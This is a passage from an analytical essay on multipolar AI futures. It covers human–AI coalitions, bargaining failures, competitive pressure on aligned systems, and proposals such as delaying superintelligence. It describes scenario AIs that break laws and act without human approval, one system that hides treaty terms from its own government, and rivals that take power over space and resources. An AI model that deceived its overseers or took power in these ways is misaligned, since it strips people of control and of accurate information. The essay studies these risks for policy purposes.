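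A war might leave only one survivor, so humanity could suffer the damage and end up with a single ruler anyway. There is some reason to think this ruler would be less likely to be aligned than one chosen at random. In the AI Futures Project's analysis, misaligned systems can use biological or cyber weapons that an aligned system would avoid, and can break laws or act without waiting for human approval, but aligned systems have the advantages of honesty and human help. In the three-system scenario, American computing power lets Elara-3 overtake its more ruthless rivals, but only after they have become dangerous enough to demand three-quarters of space.

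### Humans as coalition partners

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest that humans could gain influence among AI systems by joining coalitions, as small states can, even if most of the systems were misaligned. Humans would not need anyone's goodwill if a stronger player needed their help, just as the weakest player in the self-enforcing coalition of three does not.

Humans would first need something to offer their coalition partners. Today they control the chips, power stations and factories that AI systems depend on, and an AI system with human backing could use these assets without a fight. Humans would lose this bargaining power if AI systems ran their own robots and power supplies. Human help could no longer turn a losing coalition into a winning one, so AI partners would have no strategic reason to keep humans in the coalition.

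They would also have to make deals that both sides found credible. Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that bargaining between humans and AI is especially likely to fail because humans have trouble measuring what AI systems can do and understanding how they work, and because the two sides may draw different conclusions from the same information. These problems would hinder both alliances and peace treaties between humans and AI systems.

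In both of the AI Futures Project's treaties, the AI systems negotiate, and the human governments learn only what their own system chooses to tell them. The United States does well because its system reports the talks honestly. China's leaders, whose system is dishonest, agree to the public treaty without knowing what they will lose by it.

Even an honest AI ally may get a poor deal. Agent-4 and Deep-2 would probably lose a war, but they know that Elara-3 wants to avoid human deaths and would rather accept a smaller share than risk losing everything. They therefore demand more than their strength justifies. Rivals can exploit a system that cares about people in bargaining, because it has more to lose from a war than one that doesn't.

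### Competition and a permanent ruler

Peace among many powers could still be bad for humans if caring about them is a competitive disadvantage. Suppose two systems start out equal. One reinvests everything and grows by 10% a year, while the other spends some of its income on human welfare and grows by 8%. Even if neither breaks a promise or starts a war, the second will have about 29% of their combined resources after 50 years and about 14% after 100.

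Although its share shrinks, the second system is about 2,200 times its original size after a century, so it could provide lavishly for humans if the first system left it alone. If the larger system could use its advantage to conquer the second, the second's spending on human welfare would eventually leave humans without their protector. To stay safe, the second system might cut that spending until it behaved much like its rival.

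Companies face a similar pressure before such systems exist. In the AI Futures Project's analysis, a closer race gives each company a reason to spend less on alignment and more on capabilities. It also pushes companies to release powerful systems sooner, which could alert the public and governments to the danger. In the three-system scenario, a fatal error by a hospital's AI system leads one company to raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 4% to 9%.

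A single dominant system would have no competitors. If aligned, it could keep the peace and look after humans indefinitely, but a misaligned one could last just as long. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* argues that with many powers, no single failure decides everything, so people can learn from an early failure and build better systems later. Most successful engineering has needed such trial and error. But because no outcome is final, a good arrangement can also fail later, as systems drift from their original values or lose ground to less scrupulous competitors.

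The choice between one power and many is therefore partly a choice about when to take the risk. With one ruler, most of the risk comes at the start, when nobody has much experience of controlling such systems, whereas many powers spread it over a longer period in which people may learn to reduce it. If the first system has a 10% chance of being aligned, that is a good reason to prefer many powers, provided they can avoid ruinous wars. It would be a much weaker reason if developers could be 95% confident that the first system was aligned.

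### Whether to keep power divided

Recent writers disagree about whether a balance among AI systems is worth attempting. CWPS (2025) called it a chimera that would fail and cause greater damage along the way, and recommended helping the first AGI develop a benign attitude to humanity. The opposite view appears in the title of the Institute for Security Studies' *Why AI rivalry may actually make the world safer*.

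If a small gap between developers prevents any of them from taking over, a developer that fears a single ruler has a reason to race to stay close to the leader, even if it cannot win. But racing leaves less time for alignment. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also warn that adding more AI projects makes it harder for humanity to decide not to build power-seeking systems, or to detect and disable them.

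In July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed a way to narrow the gap without a race. Its plan, *AI 2040*, recommends delaying superintelligence until 2040, making AI companies more transparent and spreading power across more companies and countries (Axios, *First look*, 2026). In the plan's scenario, superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2030. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox, a supporter of the plan argued that a large gap between the AI available to the public and the AI available to one government or group of companies would be dangerous. Open research would also let outsiders see which values a company was putting into its systems.

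The plan in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* depends on the United States and China keeping to a joint system of AI regulation. To discourage either side from leaving, the plan would make progress reversible. If the deal broke down, the computing power built under it would be destroyed, in some cases by switches that the rival controlled. A country that defected would lose much of what it hoped to use against the other, a kind of penalty that most historical alliances lacked.

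A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement doubted that power would stay divided within each country. If governments believed superintelligence was coming and was as dangerous as the plan assumes, they would probably not leave it to private companies. They might take the companies over, and the United States has legal powers that could help it do so. An agreement meant to preserve many AI developers could then leave two governments with one AI programme each and no third power to ally with.
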